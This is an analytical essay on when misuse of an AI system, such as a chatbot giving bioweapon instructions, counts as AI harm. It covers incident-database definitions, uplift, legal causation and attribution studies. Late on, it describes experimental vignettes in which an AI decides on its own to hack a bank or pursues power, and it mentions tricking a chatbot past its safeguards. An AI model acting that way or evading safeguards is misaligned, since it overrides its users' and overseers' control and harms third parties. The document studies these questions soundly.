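# When Misuse of an AI System Counts as AI Harm: The Case of Bioweapon Instructions

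## The test case and the questions it raises

AI harm is harm linked closely enough to an AI system to count as that system's harm. Lawyers, regulators, AI companies and the people who keep records of AI accidents disagree about how close the link must be. They disagree most over misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, distinguishes misuse from harm by design, as with weapons. In misuse, the user intends the harm but the developer (the company that trains and releases the model) does not. Misuse doesn't require a malfunction. A self-driving car might drive perfectly while someone uses it to deliver a bomb, an example from a paper by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

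Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, make the problem harder because they mostly supply words. The same words may be available in a library, but a good answer can also do the work of an expert adviser. An adviser who knowingly helps a killer is not usually excused because the information was available elsewhere. There was also no consensus as of July 2025 on what an "AI incident" is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). By that October, the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reports, held more than 1,200 of them by Hoffmann's count.

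In the test case, a terrorist asks an AI system how to make a biological weapon, the system gives detailed instructions, and the terrorist uses them to kill people. How much of that harm should be attributed to the system, to its developer and to the terrorist? How deeply must the system be involved before a regulator should step in?

### Five levels of involvement, three outcomes

"The model gives detailed instructions" could describe very different contributions. Five versions of the case, numbered so that they are easy to refer to, run as follows:

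1. The system repeats text that an ordinary web search returns.
2. The system gathers published material from scattered places and puts it in order.
3. The system tailors its advice to the user's own means and solves problems as they arise.
4. The system proposes targets or methods that the user did not ask for.
5. The system works as an agent, meaning software that acts on the user's behalf, and carries out steps such as placing orders.

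At level 1 the terrorist saves some time. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, leaves this level out of its definition of catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of the same broad type. That phrase is harder to apply at level 2. Every sentence in the answer may be public, but finding the right sentences, discarding the wrong ones and ordering the rest takes work, and sometimes expertise. The statute does not settle whether an ordered guide is "substantially similar" to forty scattered pages.

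At level 3 the system resembles a tutor or a laboratory colleague more than a book. Jonas Sandbrink, an Oxford biosecurity researcher quoted by BlueDot Impact, argued that as language models become lab assistants and autonomous science tools, they will give more support to research, including harmful research. At level 4 the terrorist still supplies the wish to kill but not the whole plan, which weakens the idea that everything harmful in the plan came from the user. At level 5 the line between telling someone how to do something and doing it disappears. SB 53 has a separate clause for conduct that a model engages in without meaningful human oversight and that would be murder or assault if a human had done it. If the terrorist approves every order himself, the case would probably fall outside that clause and depend on the law's other test, "expert-level assistance" with a weapon.

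The levels rank the kind of involvement, not the amount of help. A level 2 compilation of obscure material could help more than a foolish level 4 suggestion, and one long conversation can pass through several levels.

Each level can end in an answer with no attempt, a foiled attempt, or deaths. Intuitions about these fifteen combinations conflict. For example, level 3 advice that nobody acts on has no victims but reveals a good deal about what the system can do, while a level 1 answer followed by a massacre reveals almost nothing about the system.

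Cases in which an AI system gives instructions but nobody attempts an attack have reportedly occurred. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some ChatGPT users received step-by-step guides of this kind. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on common terms for AI policy, would class such an answer as a hazard at most. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The answer would become part of an incident if the system's use led "directly or indirectly" to deaths, under the definition in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*.

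Organizations that track AI incidents classify foiled attempts differently. The OECD requires actual harm for an incident, so a plot that hurts nobody would remain a hazard. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, also count near harm as an incident if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system stopped it. Police arresting the terrorist on his way to the target would count as outside intervention, but a built-in safeguard working as designed usually would not.

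### Why biology is the usual test

The obvious reason to use bioweapons as the test case is their severity. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* compares them with cyberattacks and concludes that even the most damaging cyberattack would not come near an extinction-level event by itself. The worst cyber scenarios depend on some other technology, such as engineered pathogens. Because the possible loss from a biological attack is so large, even a small change in its probability is worth debating.

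Biology is also awkward to police, because so much of the science is public and useful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced models, points out that knowledge of pathogens lets a model help with vaccines and the understanding of disease, and that the same knowledge could help someone make a dangerous pathogen worse. A developer who strips it all out damages the legitimate uses. One who leaves it in has to tell a student from a terrorist by the wording of a question. (Compare a request for help with a phishing email, where the innocent readings run out quickly.)

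A biological attack also takes practical skill. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recalls the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had specialist knowledge and access to highly sophisticated equipment. A written recipe alone would not have been enough. Biological attacks therefore raise a question that people can skip in simpler cases: if information is only part of what an attacker needs, how much has someone contributed by supplying it?

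An attacker has to overcome four types of barrier: information, materials, the practical skill to use them, and a means of delivery. Developers can train a model to refuse and can monitor what users ask it. Suppliers can check orders and customers, and governments can restrict exports, regardless of what a chatbot has said. Levels 1 and 2 mainly affect the information barrier. Level 3 may lower the skill barrier if advice can substitute for experience, which is a contested factual question. Level 4 can affect the delivery barrier, and a level 5 agent that places orders affects the materials barrier.

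Chin wrote in September 2025 that he had found no credible claim that AI models were suggesting new routes to a biological weapon. He said they made steps on existing routes easier or more accessible, and reported that researchers disagreed about how much language models alone contribute.

### Uplift, causes and choices

The usual word for that contribution is uplift: the increase in a person's chance of success due to the AI system. An increase needs something to increase from, and that is the baseline, the tools and information the person is assumed to have without the system. In symbols,

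uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success at the baseline).

An AI system provides the most uplift when it helps with the step that stops most attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a would-be attacker without AI has an 80% chance of finding adequate information, then a 50% chance of getting materials, a 5% chance of mastering the practical work and a 50% chance of delivery. The overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. A system that makes finding the information certain raises this to 1.25%, an uplift of a quarter of a percentage point. A system that instead increases the chance of mastering the practical work from 5% to 20% raises the total to 4%, an uplift of three percentage points.

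The choice of baseline can determine whether a chatbot appears to give any uplift. Almost any chatbot gives large uplift to a person with no internet, but a new one may give none to a person who already has a rival company's chatbot. Every company could make that second argument by pointing to a rival. SB 53 partly rules it out, because the law's exclusion for public information applies only when the information is available from something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data).

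Uplift is about an attacker's chances of success, but after an attack people usually ask what caused it. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. In the invented example, a hundred attackers with help at the skill barrier produce four successful attacks, one of which would have succeeded anyway. If the help never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have worked, the system was a but-for cause of three of the four. With help at the information barrier only, it was a but-for cause of one successful attack in five. Nobody looking at a single attack could tell whether it would have succeeded without the system, which is a serious difficulty for any rule that demands proof of but-for causation in the individual case.

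Many people can also be but-for causes of the same attack, and the terrorist's school chemistry teacher may be one of them. Some people therefore look for an intervening act, a later free choice by another person that comes between an earlier contribution and the harm. The terrorist's decision to kill is a clear example. Others look at foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the developer's place would have expected this kind of misuse. Foreseeability does not require anyone to have predicted that this terrorist would attack on this date.

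New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, combined several of these ideas. Under that version, which AGORA reproduces in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, harm by an "intervening human actor" would count as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and reasonable design or safety measures could have prevented or mitigated it. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 lacks the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" language and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk instead, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

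### Four questions that need separate answers

Arguments about the test case often go wrong because one person is answering a different question from the other. There are at least four:

- Should anyone record the event as an AI incident?
- Did the system cause the harm?
- Who is to blame, or must pay?
- Should a regulator act?

A real case that did not involve biology shows how they differ. In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, asking about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Fortune, 2025). In a statement quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. By OpenAI's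 account, the case is at level 1.

The AI Incident Database still lists the explosion, as *Incident 886*, and the entry's summary also describes the information as publicly available. The decision to include it looks like a closer call under the guide that the database's editors now use, in which Atherton and McGregor tell them to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the system. The system probably did not cause the explosion, at least in the but-for sense. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying that the material was public, but none of the questions police described seems beyond an ordinary search.

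Livelsberger is to blame by any account, but whether OpenAI shares any of the blame is less clear. A commentary in Fortune (2025) two days later compared that argument to the ones Americans have long had about social media and guns. SB 53, the leading state law, was enacted only that September and would not have covered the event anyway, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes public information and starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or a billion dollars of damage. The event was still recorded, though the system probably did not cause it.

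The answers can also differ when no harm occurs. Suppose that a model gives level 3 advice on a biological weapon and the user then loses interest. The system has caused no harm, there is no victim to compensate, and under the OECD's terms there is no incident. A regulator might still want to know promptly how it happened. California's law separates these questions, perhaps deliberately. According to a press release on the California State Senate website, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for violations, but creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

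### Five views and what divides them

Five views of the test case have serious defenders:

- any involvement of an AI system makes the event an AI incident;
- the harm belongs to the person who chose it;
- only added capability counts, meaning uplift over a fair baseline;
- a material contribution is enough, meaning a more than trivial part in bringing the harm about, whether or not it would have happened anyway;
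- developers answer for misuse that they should have foreseen.

Some of these views conflict less than they seem to. A person could want every case recorded in a database and still blame only the terrorist, because what to record and whom to blame are different questions. Three disagreements remain once these questions are separated.

One disagreement is over how much the AI's help has to matter. Level 1 involvement is enough for people who only want a record, but not for those who require uplift. People who require a material contribution fall in between, and they have to explain what "more than trivial" means when the terrorist had other ways to learn the same thing.

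Another question is whether a later free choice stops an earlier contribution from counting. If it does, the developer's contribution no longer counts once the terrorist decides to kill, however good the instructions were. People who rely on foreseeability object that the developer should have planned for that very choice.

The last question is whether to act before harm occurs. Blame and compensation normally come only after someone has been harmed. With a weapon that could kill on a very large scale, waiting is hard to defend, and the Frontier Model Forum's members already promise safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability threshold. But acting early means restricting a system because of what someone might do with it, even though nearly everyone who asks it about biology will never hurt anyone.

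## The view that any involvement makes it an AI incident

The people who keep records of AI accidents take the broadest view of the test case. They only decide whether to record an event, not whether to punish anyone or award damages, so they can include a wide range of events.

In its simplest form, the view is that the terrorist's attack is an AI incident if an AI system played any part in it. In practice, even the organizations that record AI incidents use slightly narrower criteria. The OECD's wording comes closest to this view. The AI Incident Database is more selective, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is stricter still.

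### Three definitions

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events where "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is defined as something that could plausibly lead to the same harms.

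Deliberate misuse falls under "use" in the OECD definition without any special clause. The definition doesn't settle how indirect the link between an AI system and a harm can be and still count. The OECD left governments room to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

The AI Incident Database records an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". Atherton and McGregor tell the database's editors to look for an important role in the chain of events, though not necessarily the main one, which is a stricter standard than "indirectly". To check this, editors ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened anyway, the same question that made the Las Vegas explosion a close call. The database classifies dangers that have not yet led to any harm or near harm separately, as AI issues.

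CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires more than involvement. Its definition has four elements: an entity (a person, place or thing), a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, a link by which that harm "can be directly linked to a consequence of the behavior of" an AI system, and the AI system itself. A harm issue is harm that has not occurred but reasonably could, so CSET's "AI harm" includes some cases in which nobody gets hurt.

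The most important element here is the direct link. CSET gives the example of a child who dials a random number and runs up an expensive call on a phone that contains an AI assistant. The assistant's behaviour has nothing to do with the call. Hoffmann and Frase also exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes after a maintenance check. They do count the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the car's AI model had trouble recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians. The child's assistant is comparable to a chatbot that sits unused on the terrorist's phone, not to one whose instructions he follows.

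For this element, CSET's annotators, who classify entries in the AI Incident Database, ask whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked to the adverse outcome". According to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, "yes" means that the technology was involved, that its behaviour can be directly linked to the harm, and that the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently. "No" means there is no such link, and "maybe" means the link is unclear. Hoffmann and Frase's glossary is stricter, requiring that the harm "would not have occurred" without the AI's behaviour.

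That one word makes a large difference in the test case. Suppose the terrorist also owned a good textbook. His victims might have lived if the chatbot had refused him, but nobody could say with confidence that they would have. An annotator could therefore answer "yes" in a case that fails the glossary's definition.

All three schemes count misuse, and Atherton and McGregor give a deepfake used in a scam as an example. Hoffmann makes misuse one of six mechanisms of harm. Harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems are intentional, while AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm are unintentional. Integration harm occurs when a working system does damage because it does not suit its setting. Hoffmann separates misuse from harm by design because they need different remedies.

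The mechanisms are often hard to tell apart from outside. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures. In 48, she could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders usually cannot see which model was behind the system. The mechanisms can also combine. For example, a terrorist who first tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards has both attacked and misused the system.

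### The fifteen cases

The table applies each definition to the five levels and three outcomes. It assumes that the terrorist relied on the system's help, that at level 3 and above he could not easily have managed without it, and that police stopped him in the foiled cases. "Open" means the wording supports more than one answer.

| Level | Outcome | OECD definition | Database rule | CSET framework |
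|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeats public text | No attempt | Open: hazard or nothing | Open: issue or out of scope | Probably not AI harm |
| | Foiled | Open: hazard or nothing | Probably out of scope | Probably not AI harm |
| | Deaths | Open: incident or nothing | Probably out of scope | Probably not AI harm |
| 2. Compiles scattered text | No attempt | Hazard | Issue | Open |
| | Foiled | Hazard | Open | Open |
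| | Deaths | Incident | Open | Open |
| 3. Tailors advice | No attempt | Hazard | Issue | Harm issue |
| | Foiled | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Harm issue |
| | Deaths | Incident | Incident | Harm event |
| 4. Proposes targets or methods | No attempt | Hazard | Issue | Harm issue |
| | Foiled | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Harm issue |
| | Deaths | Incident | Incident | Harm event |
| 5. Carries out steps | No attempt | Hazard | Open: issue or near harm | Harm issue |
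| | Foiled | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Harm issue |
| | Deaths | Incident | Incident | Harm event |

At level 2, the database and CSET both depend on whether this terrorist could have put the material together himself, which may be hard to establish. The OECD's definition avoids this problem because "indirectly" has no lower limit, which is also why level 1 stays open.

Level 4 is easier to meet than it looks because the database's check concerns the specific harm that occurred. If the system proposed the target, the case qualifies even if the terrorist would otherwise have killed different people elsewhere.

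Even Level 5, the deepest kind of involvement, could fail the check. If an agent ordered supplies that the terrorist could have bought himself in ten minutes, the attack would have happened in much the same way without it. But Atherton and McGregor list the ability to execute an action among the ways a system can be implicated, so an editor would probably still include the case. If the agent places the orders and the terrorist then changes his mind, the case may not count as near harm, which requires an outside intervention. It is unclear from the guide whether a change of heart counts as one.

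### The case for a broad record

Incident records exist mainly to prevent future accidents. The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation, where improvements to safety systems and training have cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. Its editors can't expect to learn as much from each incident as crash investigators do, because they mostly have news reports rather than wreckage to examine. But they still need to include unremarkable cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists evaluating safety measures among the uses of incident data, and a developer who wants to know whether refusals work has to see the attacks where the chatbot's help made no difference as well as those where it was decisive.

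Causes are also unclear when the first reports arrive. The day after a biological attack, few people outside the company would know whether the chatbot had repeated a web page or solved the terrorist's problems one by one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) argues that we may never know whether the harm would have happened without the system, because the question is counterfactual and even the developer's logs may be incomplete, corrupted or destroyed. The paper points out that similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

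This argument is in tension with the database's own check, which requires editors to start by answering a question that Paeth and colleagues think may be impossible to answer. The check is tolerable because editors need only judge what would "probably" have happened, and because they can enter a claim as alleged and correct it later. Requiring proof would exclude the cases with the poorest evidence, some of which could be the most serious.

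A narrow filter can also hide patterns. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog in the database's review queue two years after its public launch, made up of reports that did not meet the criteria for an incident. The definition required a risk to have been realised in some event. Reports that fell short of this could be filed under the separate category for issues.

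If a hundred people get level 3 advice on a biological weapon and none of them acts on it, a list of deaths would stay empty until someone else used such advice to kill. Hoffmann and Frase make the general point that developers can use potential harms to find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, and actual harms to see how well existing protections work. For biological weapons, finding weaknesses early is the most persuasive part of the case, because nobody wants to learn about them from real attacks.

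### The terrorist's spell-checker

The obvious objection to this view is that it would make nearly every modern attack an AI incident, so the label would no longer help distinguish one attack from another. A terrorist may run his notes through a spell-checker built on a language model, find his way with a map that predicts traffic, and unlock his phone with his face.

This objection succeeds against the unqualified version of the view, but it is weaker against the actual definitions. CSET would exclude the spell-checker for the same reason it would exclude the child's phone, and its annotators do not count an older, rule-based spell-checker as AI at all. The database's check ordinarily excludes the spell-checker too. The OECD's definition is the most vulnerable to the objection. Few people would say that correct spelling "leads to" a massacre, even indirectly, but the definition has no test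 for settling a disagreement about this.

Suppose a spell-checker corrects the address on an order that would otherwise have been misdelivered, and the attack depends on that order. The deaths would not have happened without the spell-checker, yet it seems absurd to call them an AI incident. Testing whether the harm would have happened without the AI therefore does not exclude trivial help. Atherton and McGregor's phrase "important role" might exclude it, but editors have to judge what is important, and they may disagree.

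The record keepers reply that recording an event assigns no blame. Atherton and McGregor say that "implicated" does not mean that the system was solely responsible or that the developer broke the law. A careful reader of an entry for the test case would know that the terrorist did the killing. The entry would list the company as the alleged developer, the chatbot as the implicated system, and the terrorist as the alleged deployer, a field that covers attackers who intentionally use a system.

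That answers the complaint about blame, but there is also a complaint about clutter. Editors have limited time, as the backlog showed, and a thousand entries about spell-checkers would make it hard to find the one level 3 conversation that somebody needed to see. Editors therefore need some filter even if nobody misreads an entry.

### When other people use the counts

The reply is weaker when the entries are counted. A count leaves out the word "alleged", the difference between developer and deployer, and the scale of the harm. An attack that killed thousands and a court filing that a lawyer had to correct because a chatbot invented a citation could each be one entry.

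People draw conclusions from these numbers. The OECD expects data on the types and frequencies of incidents to help policymakers write better regulations. Hoffmann takes the surge in recorded incidents as a sign that current efforts to prevent harm may be falling short. She also warns that the database depends on journalism and overrepresents whatever attracts attention, so its mix of incidents may not match the real world. Someone writing a headline about the surge could easily leave this warning out.

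The choice of definition can change which sector appears to have more incidents, and so which one a legislator might look at first. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show the incidents that CSET annotated next to the subset that meets CSET's definition of AI harm. In the full set, education has 15 incidents and public administration has 13. Under CSET's definition, education falls to 6 and public administration to 9.

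Calling an event an AI incident can also have financial and legal consequences. Insurers can use incident data to estimate risk, so a developer with many recorded incidents might pay higher premiums even if no one has found it at fault. When a law attaches duties to the term, as the EU's AI Act does for a "serious incident", whether an event fits the definition becomes a legal question as well as an editorial one.

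The reply holds for a single entry but mostly fails for totals. Totals therefore need care, but that isn't a good reason to keep fewer records. It is better to collect broadly and filter when using the data, and CSET's annotations show that this can work. Anyone who cites the number of AI-assisted attacks should count only those that pass a stated test of involvement, and should say how many were at level 1. The difficulty is the labour of classifying incidents. When Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, only 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the database had CSET classifications.

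## The view that the harm belongs to the person who chose it

People who hold this view think the terrorist is to blame for the harm because he killed the victims. An incident record can list him alongside the chatbot and the company without assigning blame.

People who hold the strongest version of this view accept that the AI system helped, and that the attack might have failed or never started without it. But they argue that many people could receive the same answer and hurt nobody. The terrorist differs from them because he decided to kill, and he could have changed his mind at any point between reading the instructions and carrying out the attack. On this view, holding the developer responsible for that decision treats the terrorist as if the instructions had left him no choice.

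The view also gives a clear place to stop tracing responsibility, which a search for but-for causes does not. It excludes the terrorist's chemistry teacher, for example, even if the attack could not have happened without the teacher's lessons.

### A free, deliberate and informed act

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the view its classic form in their book *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959. They started from how people ordinarily explain events. A fire needs oxygen, but nobody investigating a house fire says that oxygen caused it, because oxygen is always there. Gardner's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Causation in the Law*, explains that Hart and Honoré thought people look for something abnormal, and stop looking further back once they have traced an outcome to a new and independent cause. A human choice is the clearest stopping point. Summers, in *Commonsense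 Causation in the Law*, calls the two principles abnormality and choice, and concludes from work in experimental psychology that both are well founded.

Under Hart and Honoré's rule, the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the second means to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting together. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, endorsed the rule in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man had injected himself with a drug the defendant supplied. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical article on how the criminal courts use the rule, notes that the defendant had not pressured the man.

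The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists what American and British courts usually require before a later human act breaks the link. The later actor must:

- act after the defendant and contribute significantly to the harm;
- have a motive that the defendant did not supply;
- be highly culpable, usually because he intends the harm;
- act voluntarily, without coercion;
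- be a responsible agent, which rules out young children and people who are insane or very drunk.

A sane terrorist who wanted to kill before he opened the chatbot meets every condition.

The rule doesn't excuse accomplices. A human expert who gave level 3 advice, knowing what it was for, would be acting together with the terrorist and could also be guilty. Gardner uses the example of someone who sells a killer his gun. Hart and Honoré were reluctant to call such a seller a straightforward cause of the death, but the seller can still be guilty as an accomplice. An AI developer is difficult to treat as an accomplice because it does not know that this particular user is planning a murder. The model is not a legal person and cannot be convicted. A human adviser could therefore go to prison for giving the advice, while the terrorist could be the only guilty party if a chatbot gave the same advice.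 That looks like a gap in the law, though a defender of the view can reply that the adviser, unlike the developer, chose to help a killer.

Critics have attacked the rule itself. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that a drug addict taking his next dose is an odd model of free choice. English judges have also held a gunman responsible for the death of a hostage he was using as a shield, even though the police shot her, and did so deliberately enough to be liable in civil law. These cases show that "free, deliberate and informed" can't be the whole test. But they barely weaken the view in the test case, because a terrorist carrying out a plan he has worked on for some time fits that description far better than an addict or a frightened police officer.

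The American philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a more threatening alternative, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* adopts. In Feinberg's version, a later act is less likely to break the link "the more expectable human behavior is, whether voluntary or not". How freely the terrorist acted hardly matters if somebody was bound to try that kind of thing. When a system has a very large number of users, it is quite expectable that somebody will try to misuse it, even though any one user is very unlikely to.

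Feinberg also considered how hard the earlier person had to push the second. If a slight stimulus was enough, the second person's own character explains most of what they did. A terrorist who comes to the chatbot already wanting to kill needs no push. Feinberg's two considerations therefore support opposite conclusions here, and he gave no formula for weighing them.

### What the model cannot see

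Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion from computer science in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether an answer is harmful depends on what someone does with it, and that the model usually has no access to that information. Their simplest example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link. The email might only mention an urgent deadline, while the harmful part is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

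They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about general biology, so a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to guarantee that it never helped him. They add that the information is already on the internet, and that an attacker's real difficulties begin once he has it. They conclude that defences should sit mainly where attackers use the model's output, as email scanners do for phishing. They allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children.

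The argument works best when the user hides his purpose. It is weaker in the test case because the terrorist asks how to make a biological weapon, which gives the model all the context it needs to refuse. Even if he starts carefully, a long level 3 conversation may reveal his purpose, because he has to describe his means and problems to get advice that fits them.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a person reviewing an account with hundreds of queries can judge its owner's intentions much better than a model judging one query at a time. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Because the company can see things that the model cannot, the argument is weaker as a defense of the company, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't use it as one. They write that developers morally should bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from the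 beneficial ones, but admit that the law has no tool to enforce this.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that deciding between them takes judgment. This seems right for biology. A refusal at level 3 hinders a student little if the request was openly about weapons, but a good deal if it was about ordinary laboratory work.

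### The tool analogy

Opponents of rules on AI models often compare the models to ordinary tools. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building "a computer that can't be used for bad things". Nobody blames a laptop manufacturer when a customer uses its laptop to commit fraud, and the argument is that a chatbot is only a more capable tool of the same kind.

The analogy suits general-purpose systems whose harmful and useful abilities are hard to separate. It also fits level 1 fairly well, since a system that repeats a web page does roughly what a browser does. It fits level 3 badly, because the system troubleshoots a failed attempt and suggests a different approach, which a hammer can't do. It barely applies at level 4, where the system proposes a target that the user had not thought of.

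Even where an AI system is comparable to a tool, the comparison does not by itself clear the developer of fault. In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) describe Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing that Duncan is heavily drunk. Duncan then runs down a third person, Petra. The car is a tool and it worked perfectly, but Goldberg and Zipursky doubt that any court would call Owen careful. He is at fault because he knew Duncan was drunk. A developer rarely knows as much about a user, which is a better defence than the tool analogy, though it weakens the more the company monitors its users' conversations.

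### When the crime is the very risk

Many people share the intuition that only the criminal should answer for a crime. In *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, Robertson describes how the "man in the street" might say that courts should hold the mugger responsible and leave alone the more remote defendant who was merely negligent. He notes that such defendants have two powerful arguments: that they had no duty to protect the victim, and that the crime came between their carelessness and the harm.

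American law limits the second argument. The Restatements of Torts are the American Law Institute's summaries of the law on civil wrongs, and courts often adopt their wording. An Illinois court quoted one relevant section, 448, in *Williams v. Wiewel* (1976). Under that section, someone whose carelessness only gave a third person the opportunity to commit an intentional crime is normally not liable for the resulting harm, unless he realised, or should have realised, that such an opportunity was likely and that somebody might use it.

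Section 449, which a Michigan court quoted in *Johnston v. Harris*, goes further. If the likelihood that someone will act in a certain way is "the hazard or one of the hazards" that makes conduct careless, that act doesn't excuse the careless person, even if it is a crime. For example, if a quarry leaves its explosives in an unlocked shed and a thief takes them and blows something up, the thief's crime doesn't free the owner from liability, because the risk of theft is what made it careless to leave the shed unlocked.

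The newer Third Restatement drops the term "superseding" cause but reaches much the same conclusions, according to Open Casebook. Under its section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" another person's misconduct. Goldberg and Zipursky say the section is so understated that it hardly seems to deserve to be a section.

This is the main legal reply to the view, but it removes only one defence. The victims' families would still have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the deaths. Courts have only begun to hear claims of this general kind against AI developers. The reply also doesn't make the terrorist any less responsible. Hart and Honoré's rule, as the House of Lords quoted it, is about criminal responsibility, while the Restatements are about who must pay compensation. A court could consistently hold that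 the terrorist alone committed murder and that the company also owes compensation.

### Levels 1, 3 and 4

The view is most convincing at level 1. The terrorist made the choice, and the system gave him text that he could have found by searching. The exception in section 449 applies only if the developer was careless, and it is hard to see how repeating a public web page was careless.

At level 3, the harm still belongs to the terrorist under Hart and Honoré's rule, because his act was free, deliberate and informed. Good advice from the system would make it more informed. The rule doesn't depend on how much help he received, which many people will see as a defect. The reply from the Restatements is strong at this level. Leading developers already promise safeguards against this kind of help, so they can't easily claim that a terrorist's misuse was outside the risks they had to guard against.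 The dispute would then be about whether their safeguards were reasonable.

Level 4 is harder for the view to explain, even on its own terms, because the system has taken some of the initiative. One condition for an intervening act is that the later actor's motive did not come from the defendant. The terrorist probably meets this condition because he already wanted to kill. But if the system proposed the target, his reason for attacking those particular people came partly from the system. Gardner suggests that the law makes people bear more of the risk of another person's act when they gave that person a reason for it than when they gave only an opportunity. A suggested target looks more like a reason, while a method suggested to a man who has already chosen his victims looks more like an opportunity.

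Even so, the suggestion came from the model, and the developer didn't intend it. The question under section 449 would be whether a reasonable developer should have expected the model to produce such suggestions unprompted, which is easier to answer once outside experts have reported seeing it happen.

### What people say when an AI system is in the chain

Ordinary intuitions about causation are unusually important in this debate. Hart and Honoré claimed that lawyers and everyone else share one idea of causation. As Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, they concluded that jurors can decide whether a defendant caused a harm by applying their ordinary notion of a cause. If so, it should be possible to find out how people apply that notion when one of the parties is an AI system.

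In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a short story in which someone hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and foreseeability. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without each party.

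In the first study, 50 people read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack a bank. The second study varied the AI's agency, meaning how much it decided for itself, across three groups of 54, 56 and 52 people. With low agency, a malicious Henry tells the AI to get money by infiltrating bank accounts, and it does. With medium agency, he asks only for money and the AI chooses hacking, as in the first study. With high agency, he only mentions his political ambitions, and the AI develops its own plan to gain power and hacks the bank to pay for it.

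The third study swapped the roles. Seventy-eight people read a version in which the AI told Henry to infiltrate the bank and he did the hacking without help. Another 82 read one in which the AI told him only to generate money, and he chose to hack. The fourth study added the developer. In the low-agency version, which 81 people rated, the developer released the system to beat competitors even though its own tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks. In the medium-agency version, which 78 people rated, the developer had failed to test the system adequately, and Henry had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping.

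The table gives the average ratings, rounded, in the order causality / blame / foreseeability.

| Study | What happens | Human | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Henry asks for money; AI chooses hacking | 42 / 45 / 38 | 80 / 78 / 68 | – |
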